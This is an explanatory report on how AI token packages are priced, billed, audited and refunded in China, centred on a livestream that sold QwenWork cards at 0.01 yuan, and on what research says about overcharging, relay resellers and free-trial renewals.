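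*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model may produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much.

One safeguard would be to make providers disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, so that an odd split would stand out. The researchers tested this on answers to 600 prompts from a public site for comparing chatbots. Their simulated provider split some tokens further and reported the longer count only when the model could plausibly have produced the new split. With a small Llama model, the provider could overcharge by up to 11.2 percent when the model chose from a wide range of possible next tokens, but by only 0.28 percent when the range was narrower. The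 experiment used a setting that makes answers unusually varied, so 11.2 percent is probably too high for ordinary office work. The researchers also proved that finding the most profitable plausible split is computationally hard, but a provider can overcharge without finding it.

They propose charging by the character. A customer can count the characters in an answer, and the provider gains nothing by splitting the text into tokens differently. The price would then follow the provider's costs less closely, because some text takes more tokens per character. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) found that a model can give two users exactly the same text in different numbers of tokens, especially in languages other than English, so they pay different prices even if the provider is honest. Charging by the character would also remove this difference.

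Hidden reasoning is harder to check because the customer has no text to count. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show at most a summary of their models' reasoning but charge for all of it. In an example from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), one request used 2,624 reasoning tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) notes that a provider could overstate such a count. The provider could also pad the reasoning without improving the answer, and an agent service could inflate the number of calls it makes.

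Researchers have proposed ways to audit hidden reasoning tokens. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider makes a tamper-evident record of the reasoning, and an outside auditor checks the number of tokens and whether sampled text is relevant to the answer. *CoIn* detected inflated counts up to 94.7 percent of the time. *Predictive Auditing* instead uses the question and answer to estimate how long the reasoning should have been.

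*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then tested both methods against a provider that knew how the audit worked. Under CoIn, the provider could inflate the hidden token count by an average of 1,469 percent without detection, which would turn an honest $100 bill into one of about $1,569. Under the estimation method, it could inflate the count by 247 percent. A third audit, a statistical test for cases where the reasoning is visible, still allowed inflation of 50.85 percent. All three audits rely on evidence from the provider, and the paper concludes that a reliable check needs evidence the provider does not control.

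*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would bring buyers closer to knowing what a package is worth. The user signs a spending limit, and each company that handles a request signs a record of it. An auditor matches every call the provider accepted to one receipt, then recalculates the bill. This catches a middleman who charges twice for one call or leaves one out. Verifying the token count itself also requires the provider to run the model in protected hardware or produce a cryptographic proof.

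In tests with five models, the version with signed receipts kept 94.4 to 107.4 percent of normal throughput and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. The auditor rejected all 1,600 false records the researchers submitted. Speed is therefore not much of an obstacle, but providers would have to adopt the system, and customers can't force them to.

Besides a verified token count, a QwenWork member would need Alibaba to publish how many credits it charges for each type of token on each model, because the rate of 40,000 tokens per credit is only an average.

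### Refunds and disputes

China has no consumer law written for tokens, so the general rules apply. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, writes in Legal Daily's *统一计量口径守护AI消费权益* (2026) that a token package is prepaid consumption. The buyer pays in advance for a service and keeps a property interest in the unused part. On this view, several common sales terms look doubtful.

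| Term in the listing | Zhang's reading |
|---|---|
| "No refund for unused quota" | A seller cannot use a standard term to rule out every refund |
| "Valid for a limited time" | Legal in itself, but possibly void if the period is clearly too short or the whole balance simply lapses |
| "Bonus quota" | No refund if it was truly free, but misleading pricing if the buyer in fact paid for it |
| Only a remaining balance on display | Insufficient disclosure if the seller provides no record that the buyer can check |

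Zhang bases the second reading on Article 497 of the Civil Code and Article 26 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law, which limit unfair standard terms. A buyer who disputes a deduction can ask the seller for a detailed record, then complain to the market regulator, go to arbitration or sue. If the seller withholds the record without good reason, a court may accept the buyer's account of what it contains, which partly makes up for the buyer being unable to count tokens.

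The rights are worth little to Li's viewers, because a refund for an unused card would be at most 0.01 yuan. They matter more to someone like Wang Daoxing in Chongqing, whose company bought a year of memberships at once.

The Consumer Rights Protection Law also lets online shoppers return most goods within seven days without giving a reason. It makes an exception for digital goods, such as software, that the buyer has downloaded or unsealed. The law predates AI memberships and doesn't mention them. A redeemed code looks much like opened software, so a buyer who hasn't redeemed the code probably has a better case for a refund.

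Other rules concern what sellers tell people before they buy. The Rules on Pricing Conduct of Internet Platforms, in force since April 2026, require sellers to state what the service includes and its price or method of pricing, according to DoNews. This only partly helps buyers, since DoNews also finds that two cards priced at 39 yuan can provide quite different amounts of use. China's rules on livestream commerce prohibit false or misleading claims about goods. Li's estimate of 50 slide decks per card could violate these rules only if it misled viewers about how much of a card's allowance ordinary jobs use.

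If a dispute arises, the shopping platform must give the buyer the seller's real name, address and contact details, or the buyer can claim compensation from the platform. A platform that knows a seller is breaking the law and does nothing shares the liability. Huang Yinxu, a law professor at Renmin University, told Legal Daily that the duties of platforms and AI companies toward token buyers are not yet settled. Ouyang Rihui of the Central University of Finance and Economics says in CCTV News's *你囤Token了吗？* (2026) that refunds and provider closures still lack unified supervision and a consumer protection mechanism.

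Cui Lili, who studies the digital economy at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, expects disputes. In 中国新闻周刊's *头部主播，半小时卖了“2万亿”* (2026), she warns that buyers with unused balances may complain, and that customer service may be unable to settle arguments about how many tokens different models use. Settling them could require a technical assessment. She also thinks people may split packages up and resell them. A card that costs 0.01 yuan and lists at 28 yuan could bring a large resale profit, though the limit of one per account makes it hard to collect many.

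Unused balances are already a nuisance for people who need several models. Fan Dayong, who runs a one-person AI company, has spent more than 50,000 yuan on Chinese models in a little over half a year. He told Zhejiang Online that he often has quota left on one platform while having to top up another. Credits for one company's models usually can't be used on another's, whereas a phone data plan works with any app.

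None of the coverage mentions any complaints about the QwenWork card itself. Buyers had paid almost nothing, so they had little reason to complain.

### Did the card renew automatically?

The coverage doesn't settle whether the cards renew automatically. 中国新闻周刊 asks how many buyers will be willing to renew at 28 yuan after a month, which suggests that buyers would have to opt in, but could also describe buyers deciding not to cancel. If a card activated on the night of the livestream renewed automatically, the first renewal charge would have come around 2 December, after nearly all the reports appeared.

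Cheap trials often renew automatically as paid memberships. 北京日报's *APP自动续费提醒，为什么总是“看不见”“不知道”？* (2026) describes a graduating student who paid 0.1 yuan in May for a seven-day trial of a document scanner from Quark, another Alibaba product. He thought he was buying only the trial, but at about five in the morning on 21 May the service took 98 yuan through Alipay for six months of membership. He discovered the charge some time later, and a reporter helped him find the renewal notice among a mass of marketing messages in the app.

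The pricing rules require a seller to remind the customer conspicuously before each automatic charge, but 北京日报 found that there is no common standard for "conspicuous". Some apps send a text message with the amount and date, while others put the notice several pages deep. Li's buyers could check in Alipay, which lists the automatic payments a customer has authorised.

### Cheap access from unofficial sellers

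Confusion about prices also helps unauthorised sellers. CCTV News found people on shopping and second-hand sites offering access to well-known models for between a few yuan and a few tens of yuan, with promises such as unlimited use. Some share one account among many customers, while others sell keys, the codes that let software use a model at the account holder's expense. Several AI companies told CCTV that they had not authorised such sales, and that whoever rents out an account can see everything the customer types. The AI company can presumably also close the account, cutting off the customer's access.

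A reporter for Shanghai Observer (*百万Token额度迅速耗尽，还欠费！*, 2026) investigated AI day cards that cost a few yuan and promised the full version of a model. The million-token allowance soon ran out, and the account then went into debt. The token count may have been accurate, since a million tokens wouldn't cover two of the 20-step jobs above. The debt is worse, because people normally expect a prepaid card to stop working when it is empty.

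Relays, a more technical version of the same trade, pass customers' requests to a model company and send back the answers. A relay can read everything that goes through it and could substitute a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 relays used in 187 academic papers. It tested three closely and found inconsistent behaviour and signs that some of the models they sold were not what they claimed.

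*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The researchers sent the same knowledge questions to each relay and to the official service, then compared the answers. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different results, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, the gap between the two groups could be due to chance, and a relay's settings can change its answers even if it uses the right model. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had changed from suspect to normal or the other way round, so a relay that passes once may not pass again.

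The billing results are more relevant to token packages. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. On a short question, even the smallest of these surpluses could cancel out a large discount on the price per token. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six relays, and each had deducted exactly the amount its reported usage and listed prices came to. One of the six was among the five that reported extra tokens, so its customers paid for those tokens.

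The researchers chose relays with English websites and tested them from the United States, so the results may not apply to sellers on Chinese second-hand sites, but buyers there have no easier way to check what they are getting. The manager of a Wenzhou company that resells more than 200 models told Zhejiang Online that some informal platforms mix cheap models with expensive ones, and that customers who notice rarely have proof. He competes with those platforms, but the relay studies support his claim.

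### Do side-by-side prices help?

Xinhua presents the shopping platforms as an improvement because the AI companies' own billing systems gave people little information about unit prices and few ways to compare them. 零态LT adds that the platforms have established payment and after-sales systems and a reputation that reassures people who don't know the brand.

This helps someone choosing between two sellers of the same package. The buyer who got a DeepSeek plan for 39.8 yuan instead of 59 did not need to know what a token was. A list of prices is much less useful for choosing between companies, because it would show the 30-yuan packages in the example above side by side, and A would look twice as good as B.

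Better labels would help more. 零态LT wants listings to state which models a package covers, how long the quota lasts, when users have to queue, what extra use costs and how refunds work. Huang also wants sellers to explain how usage is counted and buyers to be able to see their usage in detail. Huang thinks platforms and sellers could do this without waiting for a new standard.

For most people, the most useful label would be an estimate of how much work a package can complete. An office worker learns more from Li's figure of 50 slide decks than from a figure of 20 million tokens. But Alibaba based its task estimates on its own standard tests, and other companies could choose easier ones. If an independent body ran the same tasks on every service and published what they cost on each, shoppers could compare services without counting tokens. Until then, the best test is probably to run one familiar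 task on the free version and see how much quota it uses, although the free version may run a different model.

### Attempts to standardise tokens

Several Chinese institutions are working on a common measure of tokens, but none has produced one that shoppers can use. Xinhua's *梳理运营商的新增“计费单元”——词元* (2026) reports that in June the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology was drafting standards for metering and billing. Wang Wei of the National Data Development Research Institute said in 南都N视频's *对话国家数研院王威* (2026) that the framework for measuring tokens was still under study. He accepts the popular comparison with electricity in that both are supplied centrally and used on demand, but notes that electricity has mature meters and prices.

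The academy has already published a performance baseline for companies that sell tokens to businesses. A service must produce at least 55 tokens per second, begin its answer within 0.9 seconds and complete at least 99.9 percent of requests. These thresholds measure speed and reliability, so a service could meet all three and still miscount tokens or overcharge for cached input. Wang Yuntao's comparison of the baseline to a certified taximeter therefore overstates what the baseline checks.

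Zhang wants national or industry standards to define a token and specify how models split text and how companies count input, output, hidden instructions and cached text. He explains that tokens fall outside China's metrology law, so inspectors can't certify a token counter as they would an electricity meter. Outside firms could instead check sellers against the standard and audit them regularly. Wang Jiandong of the State Information Center also calls for standard conversion rules and third-party verification. Experiments by Hoque and colleagues show that the reliability of such checks depends on what evidence companies have to hand over.

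Making every model split text in the same way would be difficult, because each model learns with a particular vocabulary that companies can't easily replace afterwards. A more practical approach is to convert the models' tokens into a common unit for billing. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) proposes a unit based on the computing needed to produce a single token with a particular small model on a particular setup. A token from a larger model, or one that follows a long document, would count as more units.

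They also prove that no such meter can be perfect. A chip that serves many requests together reads the model's parameters once for the whole group, so each request costs less when the service is busy, and identical requests can cost different amounts to serve. If a meter gives identical requests the same reading whatever other customers are doing, and its readings add up to the total, it can't also match the cost of each request exactly.

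The remaining error may still be small enough for commercial use. In a simulation based on measurements from three graphics chips, plain token counting mispriced customers by a factor of 7.36. The common unit reduced this to 2.39, and a later adjustment for how busy the service had been cut it to 1.06. That accuracy would help companies settle accounts with one another and let a shopper compare how much computing two packages contain. The shopper still would not know whether the slides would be any good, or how many failed attempts they would have to pay for.

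## Does the sale show that people will pay for AI?

About 100,000 people ordered a month of QwenWork for 0.01 yuan, but their orders are weak evidence of whether they would pay 28 yuan for the next month. Nobody had surveyed these buyers, so the analysts who commented on the broadcast judged them mainly by Li's usual audience.

### Newcomers, bargain hunters and people who already used AI

In Yicai Global's report, Zhang Yi of iiMedia treats the broadcast as a way to bring a subject that technology companies had discussed among themselves into everyday shopping. On that view, it could succeed even if nobody renewed. A veteran of the livestream trade similarly told 中国新闻周刊 that AI tools have long been easy to get, but most people lack an occasion to start using them seriously, and a familiar host can provide one. A viewer who watched the homework demonstration and later subscribed to Doubao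 would then count as a success, even though the subscription would not appear in Alibaba's sales.

That makes the claim hard to test. Someone would have had to ask viewers before the show, and again a few weeks later, what an agent does. Public awareness was also growing without Li's help. The number of monthly users of AI office services rose 84.4 percent between July and October, according to QuestMobile figures in 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026).

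Cui Lili of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics doubts that the buyers were really paying for AI. She told 中国新闻周刊 that most of Li's viewers are women, including office workers and mothers, and she thinks the mothers had almost no contact with AI computing before. Most buyers were probably just collecting giveaways (薅羊毛, literally "plucking wool"). Using tokens takes some skill and knowledge, so a card might be of little use to a complete beginner.

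Cui credits the show with explaining an unfamiliar unit to the public, and says the long-term effect depends on the activation rate. She disagrees with Zhang about whether the people who learned something are also customers.

Her description of the audience may be out of date. More than half of China's population had used generative AI by the middle of 2026, according to official figures in 零态LT, and 32.5 percent of those users had used it to write work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. Many of the office workers watching Li must have been among them. But asking a free chatbot for a summary takes less effort than giving an agent a folder of files, so Cui could still be right about how much they would use the card.

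The one buyer Xinhua interviewed already used AI. Zhang Ji, an office worker at a tobacco processing company in Shandong, had used Qwen for work documents since May and had also tried Doubao and DeepSeek. In August she had Qwen plan a family trip to Singapore, including the journey from the airport and sights suitable for a small child. She considered it normal to pay for more AI capability. She was surprised to find tokens on sale in Li's show, and ordered a card at once because it was so cheap.

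She was therefore a bargain hunter who also had a use for the product, and neither analyst describes that kind of buyer. Zou, the Hangzhou father who compared two models on Tencent's WorkBuddy, was also an experienced buyer, as was the anonymous heavy user who went through a card in two tasks. Three people out of 100,000 are weak evidence, especially because reporters look for buyers who can talk about tokens. But if such buyers were common, Alibaba did more to bring existing AI users to a new product than to attract people new to AI.

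### What can a price of 0.01 yuan reveal?

An order at 0.01 yuan shows only that the buyer expected the card to be worth slightly more than that. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a chance *q* that she will use the card, and that a month of use would be worth *v* yuan to her. Leaving aside the trouble of ordering, she gains by buying if

*q* × *v* > 0.01

If a month of use is worth the full 28 yuan to a buyer, the card is worth ordering at the sale price as long as the chance of using it is better than 1 in 2,800. At the normal price, the buyer would have to be certain of using it just to break even. A sensible person could therefore order the card in November with almost no intention of opening QwenWork, yet refuse it at 28 yuan.

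The sale gives one point on a demand curve, which relates a product's price to the number of people who buy it. The number of Li's buyers who would have paid 28 yuan that night could be anything from zero to 100,000. As 零态LT says, the result reflects the appeal of the promotion and the size of the host's following, and cannot be extended to normal prices.

The people who didn't order are more informative than those who did. Anyone who understood the offer and turned it down at 0.01 yuan would surely not have paid 28. Alibaba has not published the audience for the segment, but Li's shows drew about 20 million views a day in 2021. If even 1 million people saw the offer, nine in ten of them didn't order. Some will have been existing QwenWork users, who couldn't activate the card, and others may have feared an automatic renewal or not understood what the product was for. Those who didn't understand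 it could still become customers once they know what an agent does, which is the best argument for Zhang Yi's emphasis on teaching.

Sales at ordinary prices offer a rough comparison. 零态LT notes that many of the token listings with only about a hundred sales each were priced about the same as on the companies' own sites. Those products were different and had no famous host promoting them, so comparing their sales with Li's 100,000 can't separate the effect of price from the effect of Li. QwenWork's 11 November offer, which priced the first month at about 9 yuan, would have been a better test, but Alibaba has not said how many people took it.

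### The one-cent chocolate

Prices close to zero can also change how people choose. In *Zero as a Special Price* (2007), Kristina Shampanier, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely offered passers-by one chocolate each, either a Lindt truffle for 15 cents or a Hershey's Kiss, a much plainer sweet, for 1 cent. Of those who bought one, 73 percent chose the truffle. When the researchers cut both prices by a cent, making the Kiss free, 69 percent chose the Kiss.

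The truffle cost 14 cents more than the Kiss in both cases, so people weighing price against benefit should have made much the same choices. The nuisance of finding a coin doesn't seem to explain the change, because it also appeared at a cafeteria till where customers were already paying for other things. The researchers favour an emotional explanation, which is that people enjoy a free item because it has no downside. The effect largely disappeared when participants had to compare the two options carefully before choosing.

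Strictly speaking, Li's card is comparable to the one-cent Kiss in the experiment, because it had a price. But 0.01 yuan is the smallest sum in the Chinese currency, worth about a seventh of an American cent, and a viewer paying by phone never handles a coin. Zhang Ji's remark suggests that the card felt free or nearly free. The host's countdown from three also left viewers little time for careful comparison.

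If so, some people ordered because the price was pleasing and might have ignored the card at 1 yuan. The experiment can't show how many, since its participants chose between two familiar sweets, while Li offered one unfamiliar service. It also ended when people took their chocolate, so it didn't test whether people who accept a free sample later pay for the product. Research on free trials comes closer to answering that question.

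### What happened to television customers after a free trial

*The Challenge of Retaining Customers Acquired with Free Trials* (Datta, Foubert and van Heerde, 2015) followed 16,512 customers of a large European digital television company. For ten months, the company offered new customers either a regular 12-month contract, at about 16 euros a month, or the same service free for the first three months. Trial customers could return the set-top box to a shop within those three months. If they kept it, the trial became a paid contract for the remaining nine months.

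| | Free trial | Regular contract |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 12,612 | 3,900 |
| Left by the end of the study | 48% | 34% |
| Channel changes per month | 169 | 189 |
| Average value to the company over three years | €101 | €245 |

The last row covers only customers who stayed beyond the first three months and comes from a simulation based on their behaviour. In the simulation, a trial customer is worth 59 percent less than a regular one, after subtracting the cost of winning and keeping them. By this estimate, a free trial must bring in 2.42 times as many lasting customers as the regular offer to be worth as much to the company.

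People who choose a free trial may already be less keen on the service. To allow for this, the researchers paired each trial customer with a similar regular customer, using details such as age, income and how much advertising the person had received. Trial customers were still more likely to leave, even after they had started paying. The researchers suggest that people who sign up because of an offer attribute their decision to the offer and feel less committed to the company.

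A 1 percent increase in use just after the trial raised a trial customer's value by 0.75 percent, but a regular customer's by only 0.17 percent. Trial customers also responded more strongly to advertising and direct contact. The company contacted them about twice as often as regular customers, and once the free months were over, their actual retention was much like that of regular customers. The company could therefore partly make up for a weak start.

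The general pattern probably holds for QwenWork. Buyers who came for the price are likely to leave sooner than people who signed up at 28 yuan, and those who use the service often are most likely to stay. But the television retention figures are almost certainly too high for Li's audience. The television customers already had broadband from the same company, were familiar with television and had a set-top box at home. They also had to go to a shop to avoid paying. A QwenWork purchase took a few seconds and cost 0.01 yuan, and the buyer might never redeem the card.

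The American Marketing Association summarises a 2022 study, by a marketing researcher also named Li, of free trials at a leading online software company. Frequent use during the trial made people more likely to subscribe, but the subscription rate fell as they tried a wider variety of the company's products. If QwenWork's users behave similarly, someone who makes the same report every Friday is a better prospect than someone who tries a practice game, a fishing map and a slide deck once each. The broadcast promoted the variety of uses, which may help attract orders more than it helps renewals.

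The timing of a trial also matters. Foubert, who co-wrote the television study, wrote in a later article that companies should wait to offer trials until a service has been well tested in use, because a bad trial can lose customers who might otherwise have joined later. QwenWork had been open to the public for three months when Li sold it. Alibaba had improved it since then, but a beginner whose first long task failed might still conclude that agents don't work.

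### How many people in China pay for AI?

Most Chinese AI users pay nothing. Xinhua reports that a survey published in May by Tencent Research Institute found that 9.8 percent of AI users had ever paid for an AI tool. That share of the country's 700 million generative AI users would be nearly 69 million people, but this is a rough estimate, because Xinhua doesn't describe the sample and the figure includes anyone who once paid for a single month. The survey also came out before Doubao and the Qwen app introduced paid plans, so the share may well have risen since.

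Fan Yubo of the Shandong Academy of Social Sciences sees the growing choice of token packages as a sign that some consumers now spend regularly on AI. The strongest evidence for this comes from people who paid ordinary prices during the festival, such as the office worker who spent more than 200 yuan on video-editing packages. Serious users can spend far more than the price of the card. 第一新声 estimated in August that a moderate user of AI for office work spends 150 to 300 yuan a month, and a heavy user over 500.

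Results from the two largest chatbots do not show that such spending is common. According to 科技头版, ByteDance had still not disclosed by mid-August how many Doubao users pay, and a person close to Doubao had said that the share who pay would not be a main target for 2026. In June, before the paid plans had had time to add much revenue, the business news outlet LatePost reported that Doubao took in less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions. That is less than 0.08 yuan a month for each of its 382 million monthly users.

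科技头版's estimate of the Qwen app's subscription income uses an assumed share of paying users, not a reported one. The free versions are a large part of why both companies have difficulty getting people to pay. Doubao's free quota, for example, is meant to cover everyday needs, according to 南都N视频. Someone can therefore depend on AI at work and still have no reason to subscribe.

QwenWork passed 30 million users in its first month, more than half of them business users, according to *千问办公上线首月用户数突破3000万，企业用户占比过半* (叶, 2026). It was ahead of its rivals in QuestMobile's October figures, published on 1 December.

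| Office service | Company | Monthly users, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| QwenWork | Alibaba | 46.7 million |
| WorkBuddy | Tencent | 36.7 million |
| Doubao's office service | ByteDance | 19.3 million |

By these numbers, QwenWork was already ahead of WorkBuddy in the month before Li's show, so it wasn't a latecomer still trying to catch up. Li's 100,000 buyers were equal to about 0.2 percent of QwenWork's monthly users. 数智前线's *千问办公多端月活第一背后* (2026) reports that office AI has 193 million monthly users in all and that QuestMobile sees it entering explosive growth. But monthly users include people who pay nothing, and an employee whose company provides QwenWork hasn't decided to buy it.

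The headline of 雷峰网's *付费用户占比超 20%，电商商家「涌入」千问办公*, published on 16 October, says that the "share of paying users" exceeds 20 percent and that online merchants are flocking to QwenWork. This could mean that more than a fifth of the merchants pay, which would be a high rate, or that merchants make up more than a fifth of paying users, which would not show how many people pay. Either way, the figure concerns merchants, who can set the cost against their sales, while most of Li's viewers were shoppers.

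### After the promotional month

Cards activated on the night of the broadcast expired around 2 December. By 5 December, no figures had appeared for activation, renewal or any repeat of the sale. The lack of a renewal rate is unsurprising, because cards activated later in November were still valid. But Alibaba has been able to count activations since the first evening, and it released the number of orders within half an hour. Its silence may mean that the activation rate was unimpressive, or that the company saw no reason to publish it.

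DoNews and 零态LT both name activation, continued use and renewal at the normal price as the results to watch. Renewal depends on the other two:

renewal rate = activation rate × share of activated users who renew

If a quarter of the buyers activated their cards, one in five of those who did would have to renew for the renewal rate among all buyers to reach 5 percent. For it to reach 20 percent, four in five would have to renew, which is hard to imagine for a service that many of them had only just heard of.

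The table shows what 100,000 buyers would bring in at 28 yuan a month. In the last column, 7 percent of the remaining members are assumed to leave each month, the average rate among the trial customers in the television study.

| Renewal rate | Members who renew | Income in the first paid month | Income over the first 12 paid months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 28,000 yuan | 233,000 yuan |
| 5% | 5,000 | 140,000 yuan | 1.16 million yuan |
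| 20% | 20,000 | 560,000 yuan | 4.65 million yuan |

Even at a rate of 1 percent, the first paid month would bring in 28 times as much as the whole broadcast, which made about 1,000 yuan. All these sums are small for a company of Alibaba's size, and they leave out the cost of serving the members. The rate would be useful mainly for judging whether a larger promotion was worth trying.

The Tencent survey gives a rough standard for judging the renewal rate. If Li's buyers resembled AI users in general, about 9,800 of them had paid for an AI tool before the show. A renewal rate near 10 percent would therefore be a strong result, because about as many buyers would be paying for this one service as had previously paid for any AI tool. A rate of 5 percent would be harder to interpret. All 5,000 people who renewed could be like Zou, who already used a rival, in which case Alibaba would have gained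 customers without showing that anyone new was willing to pay for AI.

If the card renewed automatically, the first 28-yuan payments would include some from people who forgot to cancel, just as the television company kept customers who never returned the box. A second payment, due in early January for the earliest buyers, would then be better evidence that people will pay for AI, because most of them would have had a chance to notice the first by then.
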